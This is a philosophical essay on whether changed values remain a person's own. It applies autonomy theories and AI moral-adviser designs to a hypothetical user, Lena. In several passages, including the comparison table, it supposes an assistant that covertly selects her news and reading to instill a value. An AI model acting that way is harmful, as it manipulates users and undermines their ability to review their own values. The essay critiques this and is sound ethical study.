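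In the Social Trends Institute interview *Manipulated Agents*, Mele makes a similar point about moral responsibility. He imagines two fathers who take out huge loans to pay for their daughters' education. George has developed his parental values over many years, while Manny cared little about his daughter until alien scientists replaced his values the night before. Mele thinks George deserves credit for his decision and Manny doesn't.

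Some philosophers resist this conclusion. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, reads Frankfurt as denying that we need to distinguish between such pairs. David Shoemaker suggests instead that there is a present difference, because the victim of mind control cannot critically examine the values implanted in her. Weimer replies that a manipulator can leave that ability intact but put the new value at the centre of her identity, so that she usually judges other things by it and seldom judges the value itself. An assistant might do something similar to Lena if it treated kindness to animals as the obvious standard in every conversation about food, money or weekends.

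Mele calls a value "compelled", and so not authentically the person's own, if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and this left her practically unable to shed it. These capacities include the ability to assess and revise her principles. He makes an exception if she arranged the bypassing herself, and another if she has, or used to have, other attitudes that would support her identifying with the new value, unless those attitudes are themselves products of such bypassing. Beth's devotion to philosophy counts as compelled if she cannot now get rid of it. A value that is not compelled may still fail to be autonomous for other reasons.

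John Christman at first held that a value is autonomous if the person approved, or would have approved, of the process that produced it, as long as her approval did not result from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. He later proposed a different test. Lena's concern for hens is her own only if she would not feel alienated from it after thinking about it long and critically, with an accurate account of how it arose. She need not approve of that history. If she learned that her ambition began with school prizes, she might laugh and remain ambitious. But if she learned that an assistant had spent a year choosing her news to make her pity hens, she might feel that the pity was part of somebody else's plan.

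Weimer doubts that this test can distinguish Ann from Beth, because a person's response in the imagined reflection depends on the mind she has now. A thorough brainwasher could make Beth untroubled by brainwashing. The test could also err in the opposite direction, since an unusually proud person might feel alienated from any value that somebody else helped her acquire, even one she would have reached alone. Christman could require that nothing distort the reflection, but he would then have to say which influences count as distortions, which is partly what we wanted the test to tell us.

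Even a good history doesn't always make a desire a person's own, because the person may later be unable to give it up. Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful reflection to become a heroin addict so that she can study the experience. She later realises that the experiment is too dangerous and wants to lose the desire, but can't.

One response is to require that a person be able to shed her values, but then many people with deep convictions would not count as autonomous. Martin Luther reportedly told the assembly judging him that he could do no other. He could not abandon his views, but he also didn't want to. Mele therefore once proposed a weaker condition, that a person keeps a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge it best to shed it. Weimer thinks this is too weak, and imagines another addict who has the willpower to quit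 but whose addiction prevents her from ever thinking clearly about whether she should. He adapts Richard Arneson's idea that an autonomous person remains disposed to review her plans when she meets disturbing evidence. If someone had shown Luther reliable evidence that a translator had inserted the biblical passages he relied on, and he had been unable to take it in, we might doubt that he still governed his own convictions.

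### Responding to reasons

Some philosophers consider this sensitivity to evidence and argument central to autonomy. Susan Wolf, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza are usually cited for the view that a person governs herself only if her motives, or the processes behind them, respond to a sufficiently wide range of reasons. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, assumes a moderate form of this requirement and adds that an autonomous agent must be reasonably good at learning the relevant facts about its options and their consequences.

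This view explains why ignorance can reduce a person's control. Suppose Lena wants eggs only from hens that live outdoors. She picks a box with a meadow on it, but the hens live in cages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy argues that in such cases a person has, in a sense, not authorised what she is doing. Lena authorised her purchase under a false description. An assistant that told her about the cages would increase her control over her shopping, even if she was happier believing the hens lived outdoors.

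It is hard to say what counts as a reason. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts two kinds of approach. The first allows an autonomous person to hold any values she accepts on her own. The second requires her to be able to revise her values in light of objective or fully reasonable ones. On the second kind, whether Lena's former indifference to hens was autonomous may depend on whether hens really matter. Her opponents could then say that she lacked autonomy when she had merely disagreed with them. Christman and Mele avoid some of this problem by requiring only that she can reason from what she already believes and wants, and change her mind accordingly.

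Beth's case is a problem for both versions. The brainwashers could leave her reasoning untouched, or even improve it so that she weighed evidence about philosophy, work and sleep better than Ann does. She would pass the test, although she had no part in the change in her values.

### Standing among other people

Relational theories hold that autonomy depends on a person's relationships. Some theorists claim that other people can prevent her from governing herself by damaging her self-respect or her trust in her own judgement, because she needs both to form a point of view that is truly hers. Others go further and hold that being treated well by others is part of autonomy itself. Laitinen and Sahlgren count recognition by others as one component of autonomy, along with a person's capacities, her use of them and her self-respect.

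A woman might come to believe her husband after he has told her for thirty years that she can't think well about serious matters. She might approve of deferring to him, and reason well from the premise that her own opinions are worthless. She may also have stopped wanting things she cannot have. It is hard to identify a problem here with an endorsement test, but a relational theorist can say that her husband has undermined the self-trust she needs to form her own views.

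The more demanding relational theories have difficulty explaining people who keep their values despite being denied respect. An enslaved man who secretly learns to read and plans his escape has almost no standing among the people who own him, yet his hatred of slavery is as much his own as any value could be. A relational theorist could reply that he has autonomy over his values but not over his life. That seems right, but it means a person's standing affects whether she can live by her values more than it affects whether they are hers.

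Laitinen and Sahlgren also argue that AI systems are not moral agents and cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone, though the people who design and use them have duties about how the systems work. So if an assistant tells Lena that she has excellent judgement, this isn't the kind of recognition a friend could give her, but the praise may still affect how much she trusts herself.

### Legitimate change as self-determination

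Nora Ammann applies some of these ideas to AI in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. She argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In her view, legitimacy depends on how the change came about, not on whether the new values are better, because the change also alters the standard for judging them.

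Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel dozes through a concert, suspects he is missing something, and spends several weeks listening attentively until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches jazz videos that a recommendation system keeps supplying and is obsessed a few weeks later.

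Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not, because Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. She finds Finley's case ambiguous. Finley was free to stop watching but never set out to learn about jazz, and the company built its system mainly to make money, perhaps in ways that encourage compulsive viewing. Ammann offers this account as a starting point and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

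In the comments, one reader is unsure whether people can legitimately bind their future selves. Suppose you are paid a million dollars to take a pill that makes you slightly more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes you more likely to take another, so you might first sign a legal agreement that restricts what your later self may do. You would then have deliberately created a conflict with your later self over those restrictions. Another reader suggests that some changes could be acceptable even though nobody can correct their course, and compares them to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway.

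Ammann agrees that people may sometimes be better off if they can commit themselves for a while. But she keeps her test, even though it would forbid making everyone peaceful at the press of a button unless they could all back out. She thinks giving up legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

The objection is less troubling if we distinguish binding one's conduct from binding one's values. Dworkin discusses Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that the Sirens cannot lure him onto the rocks. The ropes briefly limit what he does, and he can still decide afterwards that the precaution was silly. An agreement not to take a second pill works similarly. A treatment that prevented someone from ever reconsidering their values would be worse, because they could not correct a mistake.

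### The tests applied to Lena

To compare the tests, suppose Lena gains a new value at each of the four degrees of delegation. At the first, the assistant's facts lead her to care about hens. At the second, its questions lead her to give her father more weight. At the third, its verdict convinces her that her parents matter more than her career. At the fourth, it secretly chooses her reading as well as her groceries, and a year later she cares about hens and is glad that she does.

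| Test | 1. Facts and arguments | 2. Questions | 3. A verdict she believes | 4. Prediction and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt, Dworkin) | Passes: she approves of her concern on reflection. | Passes: answering the questions leads her to reflect. | Passes: she approves of putting her parents first. | Passes for Frankfurt, fails for Dworkin: she approves, but the steering shaped her approval. |
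| No compulsion (Mele) | Passes: she assessed the material herself. | Passes: she worked out her own answers. | Passes: she chose to trust the verdict and can drop it. | Probably passes: the steering bypassed her judgement, but she can still shed the concern. |
| No alienation (Christman) | Passes, unless she would feel misled by a slanted selection. | Passes, unless she would find that the questions led her. | Unclear: she might disown the view if she knew how the assistant reached it. | Probably fails: she would be likely to feel manipulated. |
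| Responsiveness to reasons (Wolf, Fischer and Ravizza) | Passes, if the information is accurate. | Mostly passes: she notices conflicts but may learn no new facts. | Mostly fails: she cannot tell when the verdict stops applying. | Unclear: the reading might improve her judgement or only her opinion of hens. |
| Relational views | Passes: she does the judging. | Passes: practice may strengthen her trust in herself. | Unclear: she may be deferring because she thinks her own judgement worthless. | Fails: the people behind the system treated her as someone to manage. |
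| Self-determination (Ammann) | Passes: she can stop or look elsewhere. | Passes: she can redirect or end the conversation. | Partly passes: she asked and can reconsider, but did little of the work. | Fails: she cannot correct a process she doesn't know about. |

The verdicts at the first two degrees assume an honest assistant. If it left out everything farmers say in their own defence, or asked only questions that made Lena feel guilty, those cases would be more like the fourth.

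At the third degree, the main disagreement is about how much it matters that Lena lacks the reasons. She chose to trust the assistant and approves of the result, which is enough for Frankfurt and Mele to count the change as her own. But suppose her father remarries and no longer wants her nearby. Someone who understood why parents matter could work out what this changes, while Lena might have to ask the assistant again.

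The tests differ most at the fourth degree, particularly if the assistant could instill concern for animals in Lena overnight and make it impossible for her to give up. She would pass Frankfurt's test because she would still sincerely endorse the concern. She may also pass Mele's, which makes an exception for people with supporting attitudes, because she already valued kindness and felt uneasy about meat. A woman who had always despised concern for animals would have no such attitudes, so Mele's test would count the same value as compelled.

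This exception makes some sense, because a change that fits a person's outlook seems less alien to her. But it could be too lenient for AI systems that predict what people would come to value. Such a system would tend to choose values the person already had some sympathy for, so its manipulations would often fall under the exception. Mele could reply that these values may fail in some other way, but we would then need another test to explain how.

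Endorsement alone is a poor safeguard, since whoever can install a value may also be able to install approval of it. Looking at how the value was formed helps with this, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with Alice's position once she wants to stop. It seems best to follow Weimer and combine the two concerns. The person's own judgement should have played a real part in the change, and she should still be able to notice when the value needs review and act on what she concludes. An honest assistant can meet this standard at the first or second degree, but it is doubtful at the third, and secret steering fails it.

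### Consent to being changed

The assistant could avoid the secrecy by explaining its prediction to Lena, describing how it would bring the change about, and proceeding only if she agrees. This would remove some of the objections. Mele makes an exception for bypassing that a person arranges herself, and Lena would be less likely to feel alienated from a concern she had asked for. If she paid a hypnotist to make her like lentils, she would have no grievance comparable to Beth's against the dean.

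It is less clear how informed her consent could be. She could find out how the method works, how often it succeeds, whether she could reverse it and who would profit from it. But if Paul is right about transformative experiences, she may not be able to know in advance what having the new value would be like. A patient who agrees to a knee operation also faces some uncertainty, but she can judge the result by the standards she had before the operation.

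One of Ammann's commenters mentions antidepressants, which can also change what people value. Taking them voluntarily seems unobjectionable. But if someone has an extremely rare reaction and develops schizophrenia, having agreed to take the pills does little to make the resulting change in their values their own.

Alice knew about addiction from her work and thought hard before she began, so we can hardly fault how she decided. Her careful consent explains why the desire was her own at first, but it does not give her control over the desire now.

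Asking for consent repeatedly would help, though perhaps less than it seems. If the assistant asked Lena every month whether she wanted to continue, she would have regular chances to stop. But the process would already have changed her a little each time she answered. In the murderer pill example, a person could freely accept every dose and end up with values that would have horrified her at the start.

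She might also agree in advance on who should decide when to stop. Weimer imagines that Alice, who does not trust her own judgement on heroin, decides to reconsider her addiction only if her husband asks her to. This is reasonable while he has her interests at heart. But if she learns that he has become addicted himself, or plans to use her addiction against her in a custody battle, she needs to be able to see that the arrangement no longer makes sense.

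Similarly, Lena could ask her assistant to tell her when to reconsider her values. If the company behind it then signed an advertising deal with a poultry producer, she would have good reason to stop and question whether to keep relying on it for this. Her earlier consent would not protect her if she could no longer recognize that reason.

So informed consent makes a change of values less objectionable, but it doesn't guarantee that the person owns the result. It isn't necessary for ownership either. Nobody asked Lena as a child whether she agreed to acquire a sense of duty towards her parents, but it would be strange to say that the duty isn't really hers for that reason.

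### Parents, teachers and religions

Parents start shaping a child's values before she can assess them, but the historical tests need not condemn this, because a very young child has few capacities to bypass. Laitinen and Sahlgren stress that people are born with only the potential for autonomy and need recognition from others to develop it. When Lena's father asked for her opinion at dinner and took it seriously, he was helping to create the abilities she would later use to question him. This justification doesn't cover an AI adviser that influences an adult without her knowledge, but it might cover an AI tutor for a six-year-old if the tutor left the child better able to disagree with it.

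Not all parents would pass, since some teach their children that people like them should not have opinions. Those children may lack the self-trust and mental habits needed to reconsider anything. Ammann says she wants to test her account against cases from parenting and education. These cases seem likely to complicate it, because a child cannot direct her own upbringing the way Daniel directs his listening.

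Teachers can act at any of the four degrees. A history teacher might hand out sources on both sides of a revolution, or question a student until he finds the weak point in his own view. She might also announce which side was right and reward those who agree, or quietly choose every book to turn her students into revolutionaries. The tests would give much the same results for these methods as for the assistant's.

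Religions vary just as widely in how much they let people direct changes in their own values. An adult convert who studies for a year, argues with her instructor and can leave without losing her family has had plenty of opportunity to do so, whereas Elsa had very little. Being raised in a faith is harder to assess, but it need not prevent people from revising what they were taught. Luther had been a monk, and he argued against the Church using the scripture it had taught him to revere. A religion that makes this kind of criticism unthinkable, or cuts off anyone who leaves, would give its members less opportunity to direct such changes than Lena has with an assistant she can switch off.

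An AI's skill might still make it worse for autonomy than most parents and teachers. Parents often fail to pass on their values. They contradict each other, lose their tempers and compete with schools, friends and grandparents, which gives a child a lot of room to form her own views. A system that adjusted its approach after each of Lena's reactions might leave her much less room, even if its designers meant well.

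Lena could also find it harder to work out how her assistant had influenced her. Christman's test requires an accurate account of how a value arose, and she can give a reasonably accurate one for her sense of duty. She remembers her childhood, knows that her father looked after his own mother for years, and can ask him whether he expected the same from her. She can also ask her assistant why it favours a certain view of family duty, but she may have no way to check whether its answer describes what actually shaped its advice.

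## Whether ethical conduct needs a fixed set of values

Lena's concern for hens could be entirely her own and still not last. Suppose she cares about them at 31 but has mostly stopped by 36, and she directed both the growth and the decline of her concern. She has governed her own life throughout, but her friends might doubt that anyone so changeable can be a good person. Their doubt rests on the common idea that ethical conduct requires a fixed set of values. If that idea is right, Lena lacks something she needs, and an AI that could quickly give her a complete set of values would help her.

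### What might be fixed

A person has fixed values if what she cares about, and how much, never changes. She has a fixed method if her values can change but she always revises them in the same way, for instance by dropping any value she cannot defend to the people it affects. She has fixed limits if, whatever she currently values, she will not do a few things to others, such as torturing them, cheating them or breaking her word to them for convenience.

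A person can have one of these without the others. A gangster can be loyal to the same family for forty years and recognize no limits on how he treats anyone outside it. A convert who consults the same scripture on every question has a fixed method, though her values may shift as she reads. Lena could change her mind about careers, hens and God every few years without ever lying to a friend.

Limits also settle much less than a full set of values would. They forbid Lena to deceive her father about her plans, but they don't determine whether she should move away. A complete, fixed set of values would determine that too, and the result would be the same when she was 60 as when she was 30 if her circumstances were the same.

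### Relying on people who change

Other people have to be able to rely on us, which is one argument for fixed values, but they mostly rely on our conduct. Lena's father needs to know that she will come on Thursday if she said she would, and her employer needs to know that she won't falsify the accounts. Neither needs to know how she ranks family against achievement. Closer relationships do require more. A wife relies on her husband to care about her as well as to keep his promises, but she probably wouldn't want his views on everything else to stay fixed.

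Promises exist partly because people change. If Lena promises to spend January with her father and by December cares more about work, she is still obliged to spend it with him. A promise that bound her only while she felt like keeping it would be useless to him.

Very deep changes are harder to deal with. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) considers the view that a person's identity over time consists largely in connections of memory, character and intention, which can weaken. On this view, he thinks, it becomes more plausible that a promise no longer binds someone who has only weak connections to the person who made it. He imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise to refuse even if he changes his mind.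 In middle age he asks for her consent. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that he cannot release her from her promise, because she made it to a young man who has, in a sense, ceased to exist.

Parfit claims only that his view of identity makes such thoughts more plausible, and many people would say that the husband is the same man with worse politics. Either way, the Russian did not need fixed values to protect the peasants, because he expected to lose his ideals and relied on his wife to keep her word.

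### Integrity and universal principles

Bernard Williams based a different argument on integrity, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George, a chemist with small children and poor health, cannot find work. A colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, someone more zealous will take the job. Utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most welfare overall, seems to imply that he should accept. Williams objected that this treats George's opposition as one more item in a calculation, when it is one of the commitments his life is built around.

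Williams's other example suggests that he was not defending unbending rules. Jim, a traveller, can save nineteen of twenty prisoners from execution by shooting one himself. The philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh points out that Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. According to a thesis by Marshall (2025), Williams's real complaint was that impartial theories alienate people from their own ethical judgements, not merely from their desires.

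Integrity in this sense requires commitments that a person doesn't abandon whenever doing so would have better consequences overall, but those commitments need not last for life. If George changed his mind about weapons after years of argument, he would keep his integrity, though we might doubt that if he changed it on the day he saw the salary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* also reports that Williams considered ethical life too untidy for any systematic theory to capture.

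Immanuel Kant offers more support for the view that ethical conduct needs fixed values. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. A man who borrows money on a promise he knows he can't keep fails this test, because if everyone did the same, nobody would believe such promises and his principle would defeat itself. Kant also held that we must never treat people merely as means. He regarded these requirements as binding on everyone at all times. But they amount to a fixed method for testing principles and some limits on how to treat others. Kant left people considerable freedom in how, and how much, they help others, and Lena could not work out from his test how much to care about her career.

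### The exploitation argument

Decision theorists make the more technical argument that a trader can exploit people whose preferences shift. Suppose Lena owns A, pays 1 unit to swap it for B, then changes her mind and pays 1 unit to swap back. If she keeps switching, after ten swaps she has paid 10 units and owns A again. But if her values change once and stay changed, she pays 1 unit for B and refuses every later offer of A, so the trader can keep collecting only if her preferences keep reversing.

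In the version philosophers usually discuss, the victim's preferences never change, but they form a circle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it brings more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, he is back to his original offer and has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

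If the academic knew the dean's plan, he would see that the second exchange leads to the third, which returns him to his original contract with less money, so he would take the assistant professorship and stop there. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks the academic for $20 to let him keep the full professorship. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if he refuses that, the assistant post. He could keep the full professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers, but he knows that he would accept the assistant post at the end, and so would take the associate post when it was offered. Since he prefers the full professorship to the associate post even after paying $20, he pays at once.

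Gustafsson holds the academic's preferences constant throughout, but sees nothing irrational in revising them. If the academic escapes the money pump by giving up one of his three preferences, the argument has succeeded. It therefore gives people with circular preferences a reason to change them, but gives other people no reason to keep theirs fixed. Some philosophers doubt that it gives even people with circular preferences a reason to change. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) questions whether being open to exploitation necessarily proves irrationality.

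Paying to make a change and later paying to reverse it isn't always a loss, either. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, observes that people who pay to fly to Paris and pay again to fly home haven't been tricked by the airline, because they wanted to visit. Lena might pay to move to the city, pay to move back five years later, and think the years well spent. But she would waste her effort if she kept working against herself, like the company Grace describes that cycles through three chief executives with different plans.

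Even a single change of values can be expensive, though. In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, Hedden (2013) discusses a version of Parfit's Russian who is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows he will be just as fervent a rightist by 60, when he will inherit $100,000. He can commit $50,000 to left-wing causes now, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to give, whatever he does at the other. But the two gifts cancel out, and at both ages he would rather keep all the money than make both. Hedden compares the two selves to separate people who each do what they prefer and end up with a result neither wants, and he denies that the loss proves the man irrational. Gustafsson notes that this defence does not apply to someone with circular preferences, who loses even though he wants the same things at every stage.

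The Russian could have avoided the waste by never changing his values, but then he would have kept supporting the causes of his youth even if he learned that they did harm. He would lose less by avoiding large, irreversible commitments on matters where he expects to change his mind.

Fixed limits can also help when a series of small, attractive steps leads to a bad result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells Warren Quinn's story of a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he can turn it up by one of 1,000 steps, each too small to feel, and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently turn it down. Every step seems worth taking, but at the highest setting he has $10 million and is in agony. A person's values can change in a similar way, as in the murderer pill example. For such cases, Michael Bratman recommends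 adopting a plan and keeping to it unless something is wrong with the plan. A limit on how Lena treats others could work as such a plan, leaving her values free to change a great deal but giving her a point at which to stop before she hurt anyone.

### Revising without a fixed set

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a way of revising moral views in which none is beyond question. A person starts with the judgements she is most confident of, leaving out those she made when she was frightened or stood to gain. She then looks for principles that explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until they fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium and expected further reflection to upset it.

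Lena thinks that kicking a dog is wrong, that eating a chicken is acceptable, and that suffering matters whoever feels it. She can't keep all three views as they are. She could give up chicken, restrict the principle, or look for a difference between the two cases, but the method doesn't determine in advance which view she should revise.

Rawls treated a few judgements, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, as fixed points that any acceptable theory would have to fit. These resemble stable limits, though he called even them provisional. Critics object that a consistent bigot could also reach reflective equilibrium. Rawls's later version makes this harder by requiring people to consider rival theories and the arguments for them, but it cannot guarantee that they will end up with decent views.

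The method can also change. If Lena notices that she judges people harshly when she is tired, she can stop trusting those judgments. In doing so, she may be relying only on the rest of her present outlook rather than on a deeper standard that stays fixed, like Neurath's sailors, who stand on some planks of their ship while they replace others.

Jonathan Dancy goes further than Rawls. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he defends moral particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. A feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. Borrowing a book from a friend normally gives Lena a reason to return it to him, but not if she finds out that he stole it from a library.

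The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that it would be hard to trust a particularist. If a neighbour helps with your harvest because you promised to help with his, he wants to know that you will treat the promise as binding when his turn comes. Dancy answers that people can judge well case by case and that others can predict what they will do. Friends often can, but strangers know less about each other, which seems a good reason to have a few firm limits even if Dancy is right about how moral reasons work.

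Mill argued that moral opinions should stay open to revision because people have often been certain and wrong, and history has many examples. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. Kant, despite his universal test for moral principles, wrote in 1797 that women and servants were passive citizens without a vote, and he thought we owe nothing directly to animals. Until 1991, English courts did not clearly recognise that a husband could rape his wife. Someone who fixed her values in any of these periods would probably have kept some terrible ones.

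But people have also abandoned good views. In the 1930s many Germans gave up lifelong scruples, and those who later hid Jewish neighbours often said they simply had to. History is therefore a reason not to fix a whole outlook, but its worst episodes are a strong reason to set firm limits.

### Whether tidier values are better

Someone who revises her values will often be tempted to make them more systematic. Richard Ngo describes this process in humans in *Value systematization* (2023), a post about how AI systems might acquire dangerous goals. He defines it as learning to see one's existing values as examples of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they began treating Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo thinks people balance the simplicity of their values against keeping what they already care about, much as they have to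 balance the simplicity of their beliefs against fitting the data.

Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. Such a system can give a person a way to choose between conflicting rules when she may have had none. It can also settle what counts as lying, which her old rule may have left vague. But he acknowledges that systematising values can destroy the values it was supposed to organise. Someone who strongly values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its results, and begin to lie whenever it is useful.

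One commenter asks why anyone would accept this, since someone who cares about three things and finds a formula that generates all of them can use it as a shortcut and keep checking that it still serves the three. Ngo replies that the original values are often too poorly defined to keep as they were. Before Darwin, people had a rough idea that organisms suited their surroundings, and the theory of evolution changed what that idea meant. Another commenter thinks that a person who writes down a simplified system has only drawn a map of her values, which are still there, and that she will probably feel bad when following the map means acting against them.

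A third commenter compares moral skill to skill at chess, where players' rules become more detailed and gain more exceptions as they improve. This is close to Dancy's view. Another reader points out that chess has an agreed aim, to win, and it is not obvious that ethics does. Ngo himself thinks it is undesirable to systematise one's values fully or to preserve them all, and says that nobody yet has a theory of the right balance.

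Suppose Lena reduced her values to the single aim of preventing suffering. She had never been sure what kindness required of her toward hens, so the system would fill a gap. Her loyalty to her father already committed her to visiting him, but the system would overrule that commitment whenever she could do more good elsewhere. Filling gaps seems much safer than overruling settled commitments, but this can't be a strict rule, because the slave owner also had settled commitments that needed to be overruled.

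### Getting a system from an AI

If ethics did need a complete fixed system after all, Lena would have some reason to obtain one, and an AI could write it out faster than she could. Several already exist, including strict utilitarianism and the more detailed religious codes, but she would need the right one, since a gang's rulebook could be just as fixed and complete. If she chose the system herself, she would be relying on the unsettled judgement it was supposed to replace. If the AI chose, she would need grounds for thinking it a good judge of what matters, and those grounds would be harder to assess without a fixed system of her own.

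If Marshall is right about Williams, she would also risk ending up in George's position, because she would be acting on verdicts that were not her own ethical judgements. An AI also might not give her anything fixed, and under one proposal, AIs whose own values keep changing would make the decisions. So if she needed a complete system, she would have a reason to ask an AI for one, but not a strong reason to accept what it gave her.

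If ethics needs only stable limits and a sound way to revise one's values, most of the reason to adopt a complete system of values disappears. Lena learned as a child not to cheat people. She can also notice when her views conflict, look up facts and listen to the people her choices affect, so a complete system would mainly save her the effort of thinking.

The gangster's son is less well placed, because he may have learned no limits on how he treats outsiders and no way of questioning his father. He has good reason to look for help, and an AI might be easier to approach than a priest or a teacher. But nearly anyone outside the family could tell him the basic limits, and he could practise questioning what he was taught without adopting another complete set of values.

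Accepting limits on one's conduct also leaves open whom those limits protect. Many slave owners kept their word and dealt honestly with one another while enslaving other people. A rule against hurting others for convenience would help Lena a great deal in deciding whether to eat chicken if she knew whether hens counted as "others", but she is unsure about exactly that. Here she does have a reason to seek evidence and arguments from an AI, as well as from farmers and philosophers, on a single question that she can reopen when she learns more.

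## AI that informs and questions a person about their values

An AI that tells Lena how laying hens live, or asks what she would regret about moving away, appears to leave her to weigh these things herself. Philosophers have designed several AI advisers that would help people in roughly this way. The designs differ mainly in whether the adviser starts from the user's stated principles, the arguments she gives in conversation, or a record of how she has lived.

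### An adviser that applies the user's principles

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, begin with how people fall short of their own standards. In their example, someone who cares about the environment drops her empty cup into the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of or where the rubbish goes. Her mistake comes from a lack of time and information, not from her values.

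Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would take in a user's moral criteria and facts about her surroundings, then search for the options that fit best, much as a restaurant app searches a map for somewhere cheap and close. If the user also wanted no meat from intensive farms, the adviser would add that to the search and give her the best match or a ranked list. Its advice would always be conditional on her principles. The philosopher Roderick Firth had imagined an "ideal observer" who knows every non-moral fact and judges consistently, without passion or self-interest. Giubilini and Savulescu want a machine that comes closer to this than people can, but takes its principles from the user.

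Many people couldn't state their principles, so the adviser could question a user about particular cases, work out rules from her answers and store them for next time. According to Landes, Voinea and Uszkai in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, moral experts would also influence the advice by building in basic limits so that the adviser never recommended anything immoral.

This adviser works best for someone who already knows what she values. It could tell Flora, the diner who cares about her carbon footprint, which dish has the smaller footprint. Lena has not decided how to weigh her career against her parents' needs, so the adviser would have no settled priority to apply. Its questions might prompt an answer, but if she ticked "animal welfare" one evening because she felt guilty about lunch, the adviser could store a passing mood as a principle and use it for months. Landes and colleagues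 also object that it never pushes anyone to question their values. If a gangster put loyalty to the family above everything, it would efficiently help him be loyal, within whatever limits the experts had set.

### An assistant that asks questions

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, designed their assistant partly in reaction to proposals that machines should make people's moral decisions for them. People disagree about which moral theory such a machine should follow. Lara and Deckers cite an MIT project on driverless cars that questioned over two million people and found that moral judgements varied significantly between cultures. They also fear that obeying a machine would end moral progress.

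Their own assistant takes in what the user thinks and why. As Landes and colleagues describe the design, it checks whether the facts support her, whether she uses moral terms carefully, whether her conclusion follows, and whether bias has affected her judgement. It then mostly asks questions, such as why she considers this reason the best one. It also supplies relevant facts and examples of how other people have carried out similar decisions, but doesn't give her a ready-made answer. Lara (2021) says in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that the aim should be to improve a person's capacity to decide reflectively, not to influence her behaviour directly.

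The assistant could check the wrong things. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, suspect that emphasising logical rigour leaves too little room for emotion. If Lena says that leaving her father just feels wrong, the assistant might treat this as a gap in her argument, even though the feeling may be the best evidence she has of what she values.

One of Lara and Deckers's arguments against moral machines also counts against their own proposal. They imagine Geoff, who has always eaten mussels, finding unfamiliar animals on a beach that look just like mussels. If one of the animals said "cook me" as he was about to put it in boiling water, he might be touched and change his mind. They think a computer would keep treating the animal as a mussel, because it can only respond to features that somebody specified beforehand, and they know of no computer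 with any moral sensitivity. But a good questioner has to notice what the other person has overlooked. If computers can't do this, they will be bad at choosing questions as well as at making decisions.

Language models have weakened this argument since 2019, because they can respond sensibly to situations that nobody specified. A current assistant would very probably remark on a talking mussel. It is less certain to notice something subtler, such as Lena bringing up her father's health only when the conversation turns to money.

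### A model trained on the user's own life

In 2024, Giubilini and Savulescu, writing with three others, criticised their own first design because it works from a fixed set of principles, while people's values change with experience and are often unclear even to the people who hold them. They proposed a system called iSAGE ("individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics").

The user would choose what goes into iSAGE. She might include private reflections, social media posts, answers to questionnaires and transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas, and could later connect her calendar and email. Developers would fine-tune a language model, or train it further, on this material so that it picks up her priorities and how they have shifted. When she asked for advice, it would reply that someone with her past choices seems to put one value ahead of another and would therefore probably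 choose a certain option. It would also give its evidence and level of confidence so that she could disagree. Giubilini and colleagues think this would help because people learn what they value partly by observing what they do, but tend to remember their past in a flattering light.

One example is Alex, who values her family but has a new job with long hours and a lot of travel. iSAGE could point out that the gaps between her visits home are growing and suggest video calls. It could also tell her that her career has become a higher priority relative to her family over the past year, and let her consider whether she wants that.

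These two messages are based on different explanations of the same calendar. Alex could still value her family as much as ever but be failing to act on it, or she could have come to value her family less. She could also be making fewer visits because her manager keeps booking her flights. iSAGE would have to guess the reason or ask her, and it would then have to decide separately whether to hold her to her old priorities or follow the new ones.

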